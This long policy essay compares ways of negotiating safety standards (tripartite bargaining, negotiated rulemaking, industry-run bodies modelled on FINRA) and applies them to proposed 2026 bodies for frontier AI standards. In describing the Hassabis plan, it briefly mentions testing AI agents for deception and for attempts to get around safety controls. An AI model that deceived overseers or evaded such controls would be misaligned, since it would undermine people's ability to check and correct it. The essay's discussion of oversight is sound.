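# Negotiated standard-setting between rival stakeholders as a template for AI safety norms

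## What it means for rivals to negotiate a safety standard

In negotiated standard-setting, parties who disagree about a rule write it together. Employers and trade unions bargain over workplace hazards, often with a government taking part. Engineers from competing firms do something similar in committees that decide how much weight a ladder must bear. In June 2026 the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, asked governments for common standards for their industry. Whether bargaining could produce them is an open question, and it is hard to discuss without defining some terms, because people use "standard" to mean several different things.

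### Standards, regulations and collective agreements

A technical standard describes how to make, test or run something, but nobody has to follow it merely because it exists. A technical regulation can cover the same ground, but a government issues it and compliance is compulsory. The World Trade Organization's treaty on technical barriers to trade makes this distinction, as the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains. Under the treaty, governments should also regulate performance rather than design where they can, for example by limiting the amount of solvent in the air rather than requiring a particular fan.

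In practice, a committee of private experts can write a standard that binds nobody, and a regulator can turn it into law some years later, when it is late to question who sat on the committee. WTO members are supposed to base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In the United States, Congress has told federal agencies to use the standards of voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical, a rule that TIA, a communications industry standards organisation, cites in describing its own role.

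A collective agreement gets its authority from the membership and mandate of the parties that sign it. *Collective bargaining* (2015), published by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, defines it as a written agreement on working conditions between employers or their associations and workers' organisations (or, where there are none, elected representatives of the workers). Health and safety is one of the usual subjects. The agreement should bind its signatories and the people they represent, and it should override individual contracts unless they are more favourable to the worker. Its authority is limited because it does not come from people who belong to neither side, such as a family living downwind of the factory.

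The ILO also distinguishes bargaining, in which the parties decide jointly, from consultation, in which a manager or minister listens to other people's views and then decides alone. Much of what companies and governments call stakeholder engagement is consultation by this definition.

### Four kinds of body

Employers' associations and workers' unions are known as the social partners. A body that includes both of them and the government is called tripartite. Other common arrangements differ in who takes part, who pays and what happens to the text after it is negotiated.

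| Body | Who sits | Who usually pays | How it decides | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripartite body | Government, employers' associations, unions | Mostly the state | Negotiation, sometimes with a government decision after deadlock | Advice to a minister, or binding rules where a statute gives the body that power |
| Multistakeholder body | Companies, researchers, civil society, sometimes governments | A host government, member companies or foundations | Usually consensus | None of its own; it depends on who signs or adopts the text |
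| Standards organisation | Experts from firms, public agencies and other interested groups | Members and buyers of the standards; employers cover their experts' time | Consensus, often with a ballot | Voluntary until a law or contract refers to it |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Industry representatives, often with independent members | The industry, through fees | Vote of a board | Binding on members, often under a public supervisor |

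In American negotiated rulemaking, affected parties try to agree on the text of a regulation before an agency proposes it. The U.S. Code's *Negotiated Rulemaking Procedure* normally limits the negotiating committee to 25 members, at least one of them from the agency. Before convening the committee, the head of the agency has to consider whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests and whether people can be found to represent them adequately. Members pay their own expenses, but the agency may pay for a member who lacks the money and whose interest would otherwise not be adequately represented.

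If the committee agrees, the agency uses its text as the basis for a proposed rule, as far as the law permits, and then invites public comment. Even a unanimous agreement is therefore only a draft, and the state makes the final decision. Courts give the final rule no extra deference for having been negotiated.

### One rule, from complaint to inspection

Suppose workers in a plant that degreases metal parts begin to have headaches and blame the solvent. (The case and its numbers are invented.) A safety representative, a worker chosen by colleagues to raise hazards with the employer, collects the complaints and takes them to the union. The union asks the government to set a national limit on solvent in workshop air.

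Things can go wrong before this point, because somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with a cause and belong to an organisation that will take it up. Temporary workers who leave after three months may have the same headaches but no union. An illness that appears only after twenty years produces no complaint until it is too late for most of the people exposed.

The ministry now convenes a committee to write a draft. The committee needs to know how much solvent workers breathe in, at what level they fall ill, and what ventilation costs. The solvent makers and their customers hold most of these figures, so this is one of the places where capture can start. Capture means steering a rule-making or enforcement body toward the interests of those it exists to restrain, and it doesn't require a bribe. If the only people who understand the measuring equipment work for the manufacturers, the committee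 is likely to adopt their opinion of what can be measured.

Standards organisations try to prevent this by limiting each side's share of the seats. The American National Standards Institute's historical criterion is that no single category of interest should fill more than a third of a committee on safety-related standards, or hold a majority on other committees (ANSI, 2021). The cap helps, but its effect depends heavily on how the organisers define the categories. Solvent makers and the firms that buy solvent could count as two interests and together hold two thirds of the seats, while agreeing on nearly everything that matters to the workers.

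The union then asks for a limit of 10 parts per million and the employers ask for 50. Even with the same people and the same toxicology, what each side will accept depends heavily on the default outcome, meaning what happens if they fail to agree. If the ministry has announced that it will impose 10 after a year of deadlock, the employers have good reason to accept 15 with time to install the fans. If deadlock means no rule at all, the same employers can hold out for 50, since they avoid the expense for as long as the talks continue, and the union may end up accepting 40 as better than nothing.

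The committee also needs a way to tell when it has finished. Most standards organisations work by consensus, which means general but not necessarily unanimous agreement, without sustained objection from an important party. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a trade association's list of terms from standards work, adds that the process must take account of all the parties' views and try to reconcile them. The American procedure for negotiated rulemaking is stricter by default, defining consensus as unanimity among the interests represented unless the committee chooses another definition.

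Unanimity gives every interest a veto, so the limit on solvent tends to move toward whatever the most reluctant party can accept. The looser version requires someone to judge which objectors are important, and they may decide that a small patients' charity is not.

Suppose the parties settle on 20 parts per million, with eighteen months to comply. Who must comply depends on how the figure is adopted. If a standards organisation publishes it, a workshop competing on price can ignore it. A collective agreement would bind the employers who signed or whose association signed for them, and perhaps nobody else. A regulation would bind every workshop in the country, but the minister might first weaken the text or shelve it. Adoption can also be slow. Under the WTO's code of practice, standards bodies should allow 60 days for foreign comments before they adopt a standard.

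Finally, someone has to measure the air to check that it meets the standard. Trade lawyers call this stage conformity assessment, and it ranges from tests by an outside laboratory to a supplier's own declaration that it complies. An inspector needs the right to enter, a reliable instrument and a penalty larger than the cost of ventilation. Without these, the workers still have headaches, even though the standard makes their complaint look resolved.

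### Why AI companies are asking for standards

On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders held a working lunch on AI at their summit in Evian, France. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, the guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Meta, Mistral AI, Cohere and Salesforce. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counted it as only the second time that G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session, after a 2011 meeting with internet executives.

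Reporters were not in the room, but several of the remarks became public. Axios' *New global order* reports that Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give impartial analysis of what the models can do. "No single lab should be making the decisions," he added. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders not to splinter. Two people who knew of the discussions told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had both called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

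The lunch produced no binding commitment. French president Emmanuel Macron said that the participants had agreed to work on a platform on which democracies would set common standards, and that ministers would meet in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). But none of the nine statements the G7 leaders adopted was devoted to AI. Their statement on economic growth asked finance ministers to further discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier models, and asked cyber experts to share information about them. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something" (Newsday, 2026), which is too vague for a standards committee to publish as a standard.

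Companies may ask for rules partly because of what they expect to happen without them. Five days before the lunch, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. The company took them offline to comply, but disputed that the security concern justified the order. Later in the summer, the government intervened again, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A lab that expects abrupt orders has more to gain from a predictable standard than a lab that expects to be left alone. Either strict or lenient rules could provide that predictability.

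Who is invited also matters. Macron described a session of national leaders and about a dozen technology executives, and did not mention unions or public-interest groups. China was also absent. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) thought this left the arrangement's claim to universal legitimacy unsettled.

Governments continued to discuss the idea in the autumn. In September, Canada's AI minister and his G7 counterparts discussed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the G7's digital ministers, meeting on 20 October, looked to existing mechanisms, including the international and European standards organisations,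 and treated a new high-level group only as an option.

A wider group signed a declaration on 9 November (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Its first signatories were six governments, four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards, and strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This comes closer to a multistakeholder arrangement than the lunch did, but only two of the six governments, Canada and France, belong to the G7. The initial list did not include the US government, Google or any trade union.

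People agree more on the need for AI standards than on who should write them. One view is that labs, workers and representatives of the public should bargain over the rules together, with the state present. Another is that the industry should fund and run a standards body under public supervision, roughly as FINRA regulates American stockbrokers. Hassabis chose this model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A third view is that a public regulator should hear everyone and then decide for itself, as in Amodei's proposal for an AI counterpart to the US aviation regulator.

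The solvent case suggests several tests for choosing among the three designs. The first is representation, or whether anyone can speak for the people at risk and has enough of a mandate to accept a compromise on their behalf. The second is capture, which is a danger in all three designs because the labs have the staff and money to attend every meeting. Critics cited by Axios fear certification rules that entrench the largest companies. The third is speed, which means finishing a rule while the systems it describes are still in use. The fourth is technical quality, or whether compliance would actually reduce the danger, which a compromise halfway between two opening bids may not do.

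The remaining test is enforcement, which is especially difficult for an international standard because no global body exists to inspect AI labs. Altman proposed a US-led forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Those that failed to comply would risk losing access to frontier models and markets.

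## The case for putting labs, workers and the public at one table

The argument for including workers and the public starts from a weakness in ordinary regulation, where an agency and a company deal only with each other. An inspector who visits the same plant for ten years learns how it really runs and can often settle problems with little effort. But the inspector also gets to know the managers, hears about their troubles and may hope to work for them. Agencies usually respond by rotating their inspectors or tying them to a rulebook, which removes the temptation to favor the company but also the useful knowledge.

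Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed keeping the close relationship between regulator and company and adding a third party to watch it. They would let a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. They call this tripartism, and the third party could be a union, an environmental group or even another industry. They suggest, for example, that flour millers might be the best people to challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps up the price of wheat.

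Workplace safety is the easiest example to picture. An elected safety representative walks round the factory with the government inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and gets a copy of the report. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can take the employer to court. Most Australian states had recently reformed their laws along roughly these lines when the book appeared.

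### Why cooperation pays, and how it turns into capture

Ayres and Braithwaite use a game to explain what the third party adds. John Scholz, a political scientist, devised it for air pollution, and its figures are illustrative. Each year a firm decides whether to comply with the aims of a sulphur rule or evade them, and the agency decides whether to cooperate or punish.

| | Agency cooperates | Agency punishes |
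|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

When both sides cooperate, the firm adopts a cheap new process that removes a lot of sulphur, and the agency overlooks technical breaches. If the agency punishes a firm that has adopted the process, it also insists on the scrubber named in the regulation, and the firm pays for both. When both sides are hostile, the firm does only what the letter of the rule requires, which costs more than the new process and removes less sulphur.

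This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both do it than if neither does. The firm saves $1 million by evading, whether or not the agency punishes. The agency gets another 25 tons removed by punishing, whether or not the firm complies. If they play only once, the firm evades, the agency punishes, and they remove 75 tons for $3 million when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

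Playing every year can change the result. Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first year and then copying whatever the firm did the year before. A firm that cooperates for ten years spends $20 million and removes 1,000 tons. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each of the next nine, for a total of $28 million, and removes only 725 tons. With these payoffs, evasion is worthwhile only if the firm gives next year's costs less than half the weight of this year's, perhaps because it doubts that the relationship will last. An AI lab that expects the next year or two to decide who wins the race might well discount future costs that heavily.

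Cooperation and capture both depend on repeated contact between regulators and companies. Braithwaite and a colleague studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that they were less inclined to prosecute when the same inspectors dealt with a few companies in a single industry and many of those inspectors had come from that industry. These findings are equally consistent with productive trust and with regulators going soft. Ayres and Braithwaite draw a comparison with the police, where corruption tends to be more common in vice squads, which deal with the same offenders repeatedly, than among detectives who investigate burglaries.

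In their model, a captured agency counts the firm's costs partly as its own. Assume that each 25 tons of sulphur removed is worth $1 million (an invented figure), and that the agency gives clean air 60 per cent of the weight in its decisions and the firm's costs 40 per cent. If the firm evades, punishing it yields $3 million of clean air and costs the firm $3 million, which is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 to the agency. Looking away yields $2 million of clean air and costs the firm $1 million, which is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. So the agency looks away, and once the firm realises this it can evade every year. Compared with cooperation, the public loses $2 million of clean air annually so that the firm can save $1 million. In this example, the threat of punishment disappears once the firm's costs get more than a third of the weight.

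Some sympathy for the firm is useful, though. An agency that gives no weight to the firm's costs is tempted to demand the scrubber even after the firm has cleaned the air another way. Ayres and Braithwaite call the sympathy that removes this temptation "efficient capture" and want regulators to keep it. But in the example it also takes effect at one third, so an agency sympathetic enough to leave good firms alone will also tolerate bad ones.

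If there is also an environmental group that can sue, it takes the firm to court when the agency overlooks a violation, and the firm pays $3 million instead of $1 million. Complying for $2 million is now cheaper than evading, even in a single year. The agency can also punish the firm and stay on good terms with it more easily, because it can truthfully say that the group will act if the agency doesn't.

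The firm could try to win over the group as well as the agency. Suppose that keeping one organisation friendly costs $400,000 a year in lobbying, and that evasion saves the firm $1 million a year. Capturing the agency alone would leave the firm $600,000 ahead. If two groups can also sue, the firm has to lobby three organisations, which costs $1.2 million, more than evasion saves. If even one group can't be won over, the money spent lobbying the others is wasted. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

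### Captured groups and zealous ones

Companies can buy or flatter the leaders of a public-interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the group's seat should be contestable. In the simplest version, the state or a council of public-interest groups chooses one group for the seat. Other groups can compete to replace it, and its own members can vote out the person who represents them. The idea comes from economics. A monopolist may keep its prices low if a competitor could easily enter the market, and a representative who could easily lose the seat has a similar reason to stay honest.

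This does not require everyone to take part. Most workers will never read the inspection report on the notice board, but it's enough if a few do and complain, and if the others have someone else to vote for. People can't protest a betrayal they don't know about, so the details of the deals have to be public, or at least open to the group's members.

The authors worry more about a group that is too zealous. A campaign that depends on donations may gain more from a dramatic fight than from a quiet settlement. In the sulphur game, if the group sues every firm, complying costs a firm $4 million and evading costs only $3 million, so the firm evades.

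Ayres and Braithwaite think that interest groups are zealous largely because they are excluded from regulatory negotiations. Without the inspection results, a group can't tell a firm that complies from one that evades, so its best option is to sue either way. It also has little to lose by wrecking negotiations it isn't part of. A group with the data and a seat has a reason to hold back. If it sues anyway, it will have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the agency and the firm. They cite the Swedish and Australian trade union confederations as powerful groups that rarely gave up tangible gains for symbolic ones.

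They had little evidence on this point, and it was mixed. Scholz compared 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective at preventing injuries where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by how many complaints workers filed, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Rees studied joint safety committees of managers and workers under an experimental programme of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The committees agreed quickly on most problems, whether or not a regulation required a fix. This was useful because the programme's designers estimated that enforcing the regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that caused lost working time.

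When the two sides on those committees did clash, managers sometimes dictated and the workers gave way. One labour representative said a superintendent would just announce, "This is the way it is boys." Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that weakness and apathy were a bigger problem than zealotry. They accepted that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power or information of its own, and wanted the state to pay for technical consultants and legal help.

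*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that interest groups exert influence in subtler and more varied ways than the book allows, so giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection deserves to be taken seriously because contestable seats deal best with a leader who sells out. They help less if an entire movement depends on the industry's money or shares its assumptions, since the challengers probably will too.

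The authors did not consider their scheme ready for use. They had not compared its costs with those of ordinary regulation, and they wanted local studies of questions such as whether the 14,000 workplace safety representatives in the state of Victoria were better value than its 200 government inspectors. They had also designed the scheme to enforce rules that a legislature had already set. If the parties were to write the rules as well, a single public-interest group would represent too narrow a range of interests.

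### Bargaining over the text of a rule

Ten years earlier, Philip Harter, a Washington lawyer, had argued in *Negotiating Regulations* (1982) that the formal procedures of American rulemaking, meant to produce sound decisions, had created an adversarial system full of delay, expense and dissatisfaction. He wanted the agency and the affected interests to negotiate a draft instead. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), he first made the case in a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS adopted a recommendation on the subject in June 1982.

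People who expect a dispute to end up in court prepare for litigation. ACUS's *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982) criticized participants in rulemaking for taking extreme positions, withholding information from one another and building a case for the judges instead of solving the problem. In a negotiation, a company has to make its claims, such as that a test would take six months, in front of people who may know better. If it wants more time, it has to explain why, and the explanation may reveal something about how its product works.

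ACUS also wanted Congress to exempt documents given to the negotiators from freedom-of-information requests, so that a company could show them to the other side without making them public. AI labs would probably insist on something similar. Negotiation at least gives a company a reason to share information, whereas the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme sees only what the regulator already has, which may be very little if the company has withheld information.

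Negotiation also lets the parties trade concessions. ACUS thought the method suited rules with several issues that the parties would rank differently. In an invented example, a lab and a public-interest group negotiate how long outsiders should test a new model before its release. Each week of testing costs the lab $10 million in delayed sales. Publishing a full account of the tests the model failed would cost the lab $2 million, but the group values that account as much as two extra weeks of testing. If the lab publishes it in return for one week less of testing, the lab is $8 million better off and the group gains the equivalent of one extra week. They would miss this trade if they split the difference on each issue separately.

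Rival groups that bargain through politicians instead of with each other can also end up with rules that don't work. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine two sound plans for an environmental problem, one made up of parts A, B, C and D and the other of W, X, Y and Z. Each side lobbies for the parts it likes most, and the politicians compromise on A, B, Y and Z, which don't fit together. If the two sides had talked, they might have quickly agreed that this was one of the worst options. This matters for AI testing, where a long test with the wrong access to the model could be less useful than a short one with the right access.

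Harter's supporters also expected people to obey a rule they had helped write. ACUS predicted that those affected would find such rules more acceptable, and the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) lists higher compliance among the benefits advocates claim. The studies it reviews disagree, however, about whether negotiation saves time or prevents lawsuits. One reason to expect compliance is that negotiators have to defend the result to their own side. A union can tell its members that a deal protects their lungs, while the employers' association can tell its own that they can afford it. A ministry that imposed the same rule would have to find one argument that persuaded everyone.

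ACUS recommended negotiation for only some rules. It suggested a limit of about 15 participants, with no interest holding more than a third of the seats, and wanted the organiser to consider whether the parties might agree to raise prices or keep out competitors. It also advised against negotiating over anyone's fundamental tenets, which would exclude some of the largest questions about AI. Parties could plausibly bargain over how many weeks to test a model, but probably not over whether anyone should build a machine more capable than people, at least not with those who think the answer is obviously no.

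### How the default outcome sets the range

ACUS preferred rules with a deadline, so that some decision was inevitable. We can see why by working out what each side in the testing example would accept under different default outcomes. Each week still costs the lab $10 million. We also assume that an agreed standard would save it $20 million by replacing separate tests in several countries. The group wants as many weeks as it can get.

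If failed talks leave no rule in place, walking away costs the lab nothing. The lab will accept up to two weeks, because a longer requirement would cost it more than the common standard saves. The group will accept anything above zero. If a law requiring eight weeks takes effect when the talks fail, walking away costs the lab $80 million. The lab will then accept up to ten weeks, and the group has no reason to accept fewer than eight.

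| If the talks fail | Least the group will accept | Most the lab will accept |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 weeks | 2 weeks |
| An even chance of an eight-week law | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| A certain eight-week law | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |

(The middle row assumes that both sides value a 50% chance of eight weeks the same as a guaranteed four.) As in the solvent talks, only the default outcome differs, and here it matters far more than skilful bargaining, which can move the result by two weeks at most.

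The lab may therefore gain more from lobbying the legislature than from bargaining. If it can reduce the chance of the law from a half to a quarter, the range falls to between two and four weeks, which saves the lab about $20 million per model release. A public-interest group that has a seat in the talks but no influence over legislators can do little about this. Joint talks need a government that is willing to act if they fail, and that companies can't easily dissuade by lobbying.

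### The 2026 proposals for AI

Two weeks after the Evian lunch, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the executives' request for a standards body, provided that civil society and governments take part in the process and the results are enforceable. The essay says a framework that relies on voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion, not a standard."

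The essay distinguishes technical standards, which industry usually controls, from standards for how companies behave towards everyone else. It recommends that the wider group of participants negotiate the behavioural standards, with governments overseeing the process. Its examples include access to computing power, interconnection for application developers and audits of company conduct, which mostly concern competition. The same approach would be harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because people at risk from an undiscovered flaw in a model don't know they have anything to complain about, unlike a developer whom a lab has shut out of its platform.

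Brookings offers two precedents for enforcement. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that don't comply risk being blacklisted, which hurts them in financial markets. National banking regulators enforce the capital requirements known as Basel III, which an international committee wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Both show that an international standard can be enforced without a world government. But public authorities wrote those standards, so the precedents are much better evidence for the proposal's enforcement half than for including civil society in the negotiations.

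By October, the frontier labs were arranging to set safety standards without the public. President Trump had met their heads in Washington at the end of September, and they had signed a voluntary accord approving regular meetings between the companies to set those standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also building their own standards authority. Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials were making these decisions in private, and argued that any legitimate arrangement must be representative, transparent and accountable.

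Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. These results are good evidence that the public wants standards, but they don't show which organisation, if any, people would trust to accept a compromise on their behalf.

Austin's account of the administration also suggests that the default outcome in the United States was poor for the public. Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI development. Austin thinks the accord left the government free to approve the coordination it liked and threaten antitrust enforcement against the rest. In the testing example, this outcome resembles the top row of the table or something worse, because a lab that agreed to a long delay might fear punishment for it.

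Other proposals focus on workers. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for organising and funding worker and community groups so that they can take part in key decisions. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, Patrick Oakford recommends industry standard boards and sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate with a whole industry at once. Federal labour law currently impedes state action on this, so Oakford wants Congress to let states provide for multi-employer bargaining over AI.

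Labour groups and people who worry about catastrophic AI risks have begun to work together. In the spring, 40 organisations led by the Economic Policy Institute (2026) and its partners, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, signed the letter after it was delivered.

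Most of this work, however, is about how employers use AI rather than how labs build it. A nurses' union could negotiate with hospitals over software that sets shifts without meeting the company that trained the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) extends beyond employment to people subject to decisions made with AI, and draws on public engagement in drug development. It still leaves out people whom a model might harm without making a decision about them, for example by helping someone attack their water supply.

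Lab employees are close to the source of the danger. On 20 November, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy convened a conference at the Palace of Westminster on worker voice inside frontier labs, as Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) announced. An engineer who sees a model's test results before release is in some ways like a workplace safety representative who smells solvent fumes. But people outside the lab are also at risk, and most of them have no vote in choosing the representative.

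Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme would require more of governments than the Brookings proposal. As well as a seat at the table, a public-interest group would get the regulator's evidence about a model, including any test results the lab had submitted, and could go to court if the regulator ignored a breach. The group would need staff who can judge whether a test was sound, and enough money to sustain a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world.

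## The case for a standards body run by the AI industry

Most people who can tell a sound safety test from a bad one already work for the labs, so supporters of industry-run standards would rather use that expertise than rebuild it elsewhere. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the best-known plan for an industry-funded body on 14 July 2026, four weeks after the lunch in Evian.

### The Hassabis plan

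In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would need a lot of money to hire engineers whom the labs also want and to buy enough computing power to test very large models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. Hassabis doesn't say how many seats each group would get or who would choose the members.

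To decide which models to test, the body would first pick a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Other proposals define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure but a poorer guide to what a model can do. Benchmarks would also catch a dangerous model that was trained cheaply. The same rules would apply to foreign and open models. Anything below the thresholds would be exempt, including most work by start-ups and universities.

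Labs with frontier models would then voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab that shared its model in the last week would still comply. The reviewers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security was at stake. They would also test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety controls.

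If the tests proved effective, the government could require every frontier model to pass them before anyone deployed it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this could follow quickly but sets no date. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, saw the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

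The body would revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and retire those that had become too easy. The labs would help write the early ones. Over time the body would develop its own and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough, a power that raises more antitrust problems than anything else in the plan.

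### How the government dropped out

Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the proposal, Kahn reported, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser and usually opposed regulating the industry, preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly. The administration was considering something similar. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets.

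By September the federal plan had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

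OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

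The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made. 李 reports that the planners had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to do it all. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job. The administration had replaced its original choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic.

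The planners discussed several people for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Their possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. They had not yet approached everyone on the list.

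The first round of evaluations would not cover Meta and many open-source developers, although the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this would let the founders write entry requirements for competitors who had no say in them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same three labs set up with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

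The reports from September describe no enforcement powers, and as of early December there was still no public sign of a launch. However, the founders have made related promises to the White House. The accord of 29 September, which Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Authority could provide the standards for those audits. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the commitments as voluntary, so a company that failed its audit would not have broken the law.

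### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

The model for both plans is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. Its members are the firms that buy and sell securities for the American public. They pay for it, and it writes and enforces their rules. FINRA is a private organisation, but Congress has generally required brokers to belong to a self-regulatory organisation since 1983, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

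*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that public officials can overrule FINRA at several points. The SEC must approve new rules and can add to or delete from them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Twelve of FINRA's governors represent the public and cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while ten come from the industry.

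| | FINRA | Hassabis plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary review at first; later a condition of US market access | Not settled; three founding labs |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, with few details | No government role |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal court | Not described | Not described |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Independent experts and open-source representatives; proportions not given | Candidates for senior posts under discussion |
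| Penalties | Fines and expulsion, among others | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | None announced |

Hassabis's plan would eventually let the body stop a lab that failed the tests from releasing its model in the United States, a sanction as strong as expulsion. The Authority would have the industry's money and expertise but, under present plans, no power to compel labs and no public control.

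FINRA has many critics, even with its powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. An AI lab could make the same calculation. Suppose it earns $40 million by skipping four weeks of tests and the regulator would catch it half the time (both figures are invented). The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make testing the cheaper choice.

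FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. In the first year, it did not apply the label to any firm. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 brokerages that seemed to deserve it.

An AI body's budget would also be vulnerable because there are so few frontier labs. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and can expel one without a noticeable loss of fees. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, writing in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), points out that an AI equivalent might begin with only a handful of members. If four labs shared the costs equally and one left, the body would lose a quarter of its budget. Thomas would therefore charge the companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all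 their customers, so that no lab could threaten the budget by itself.

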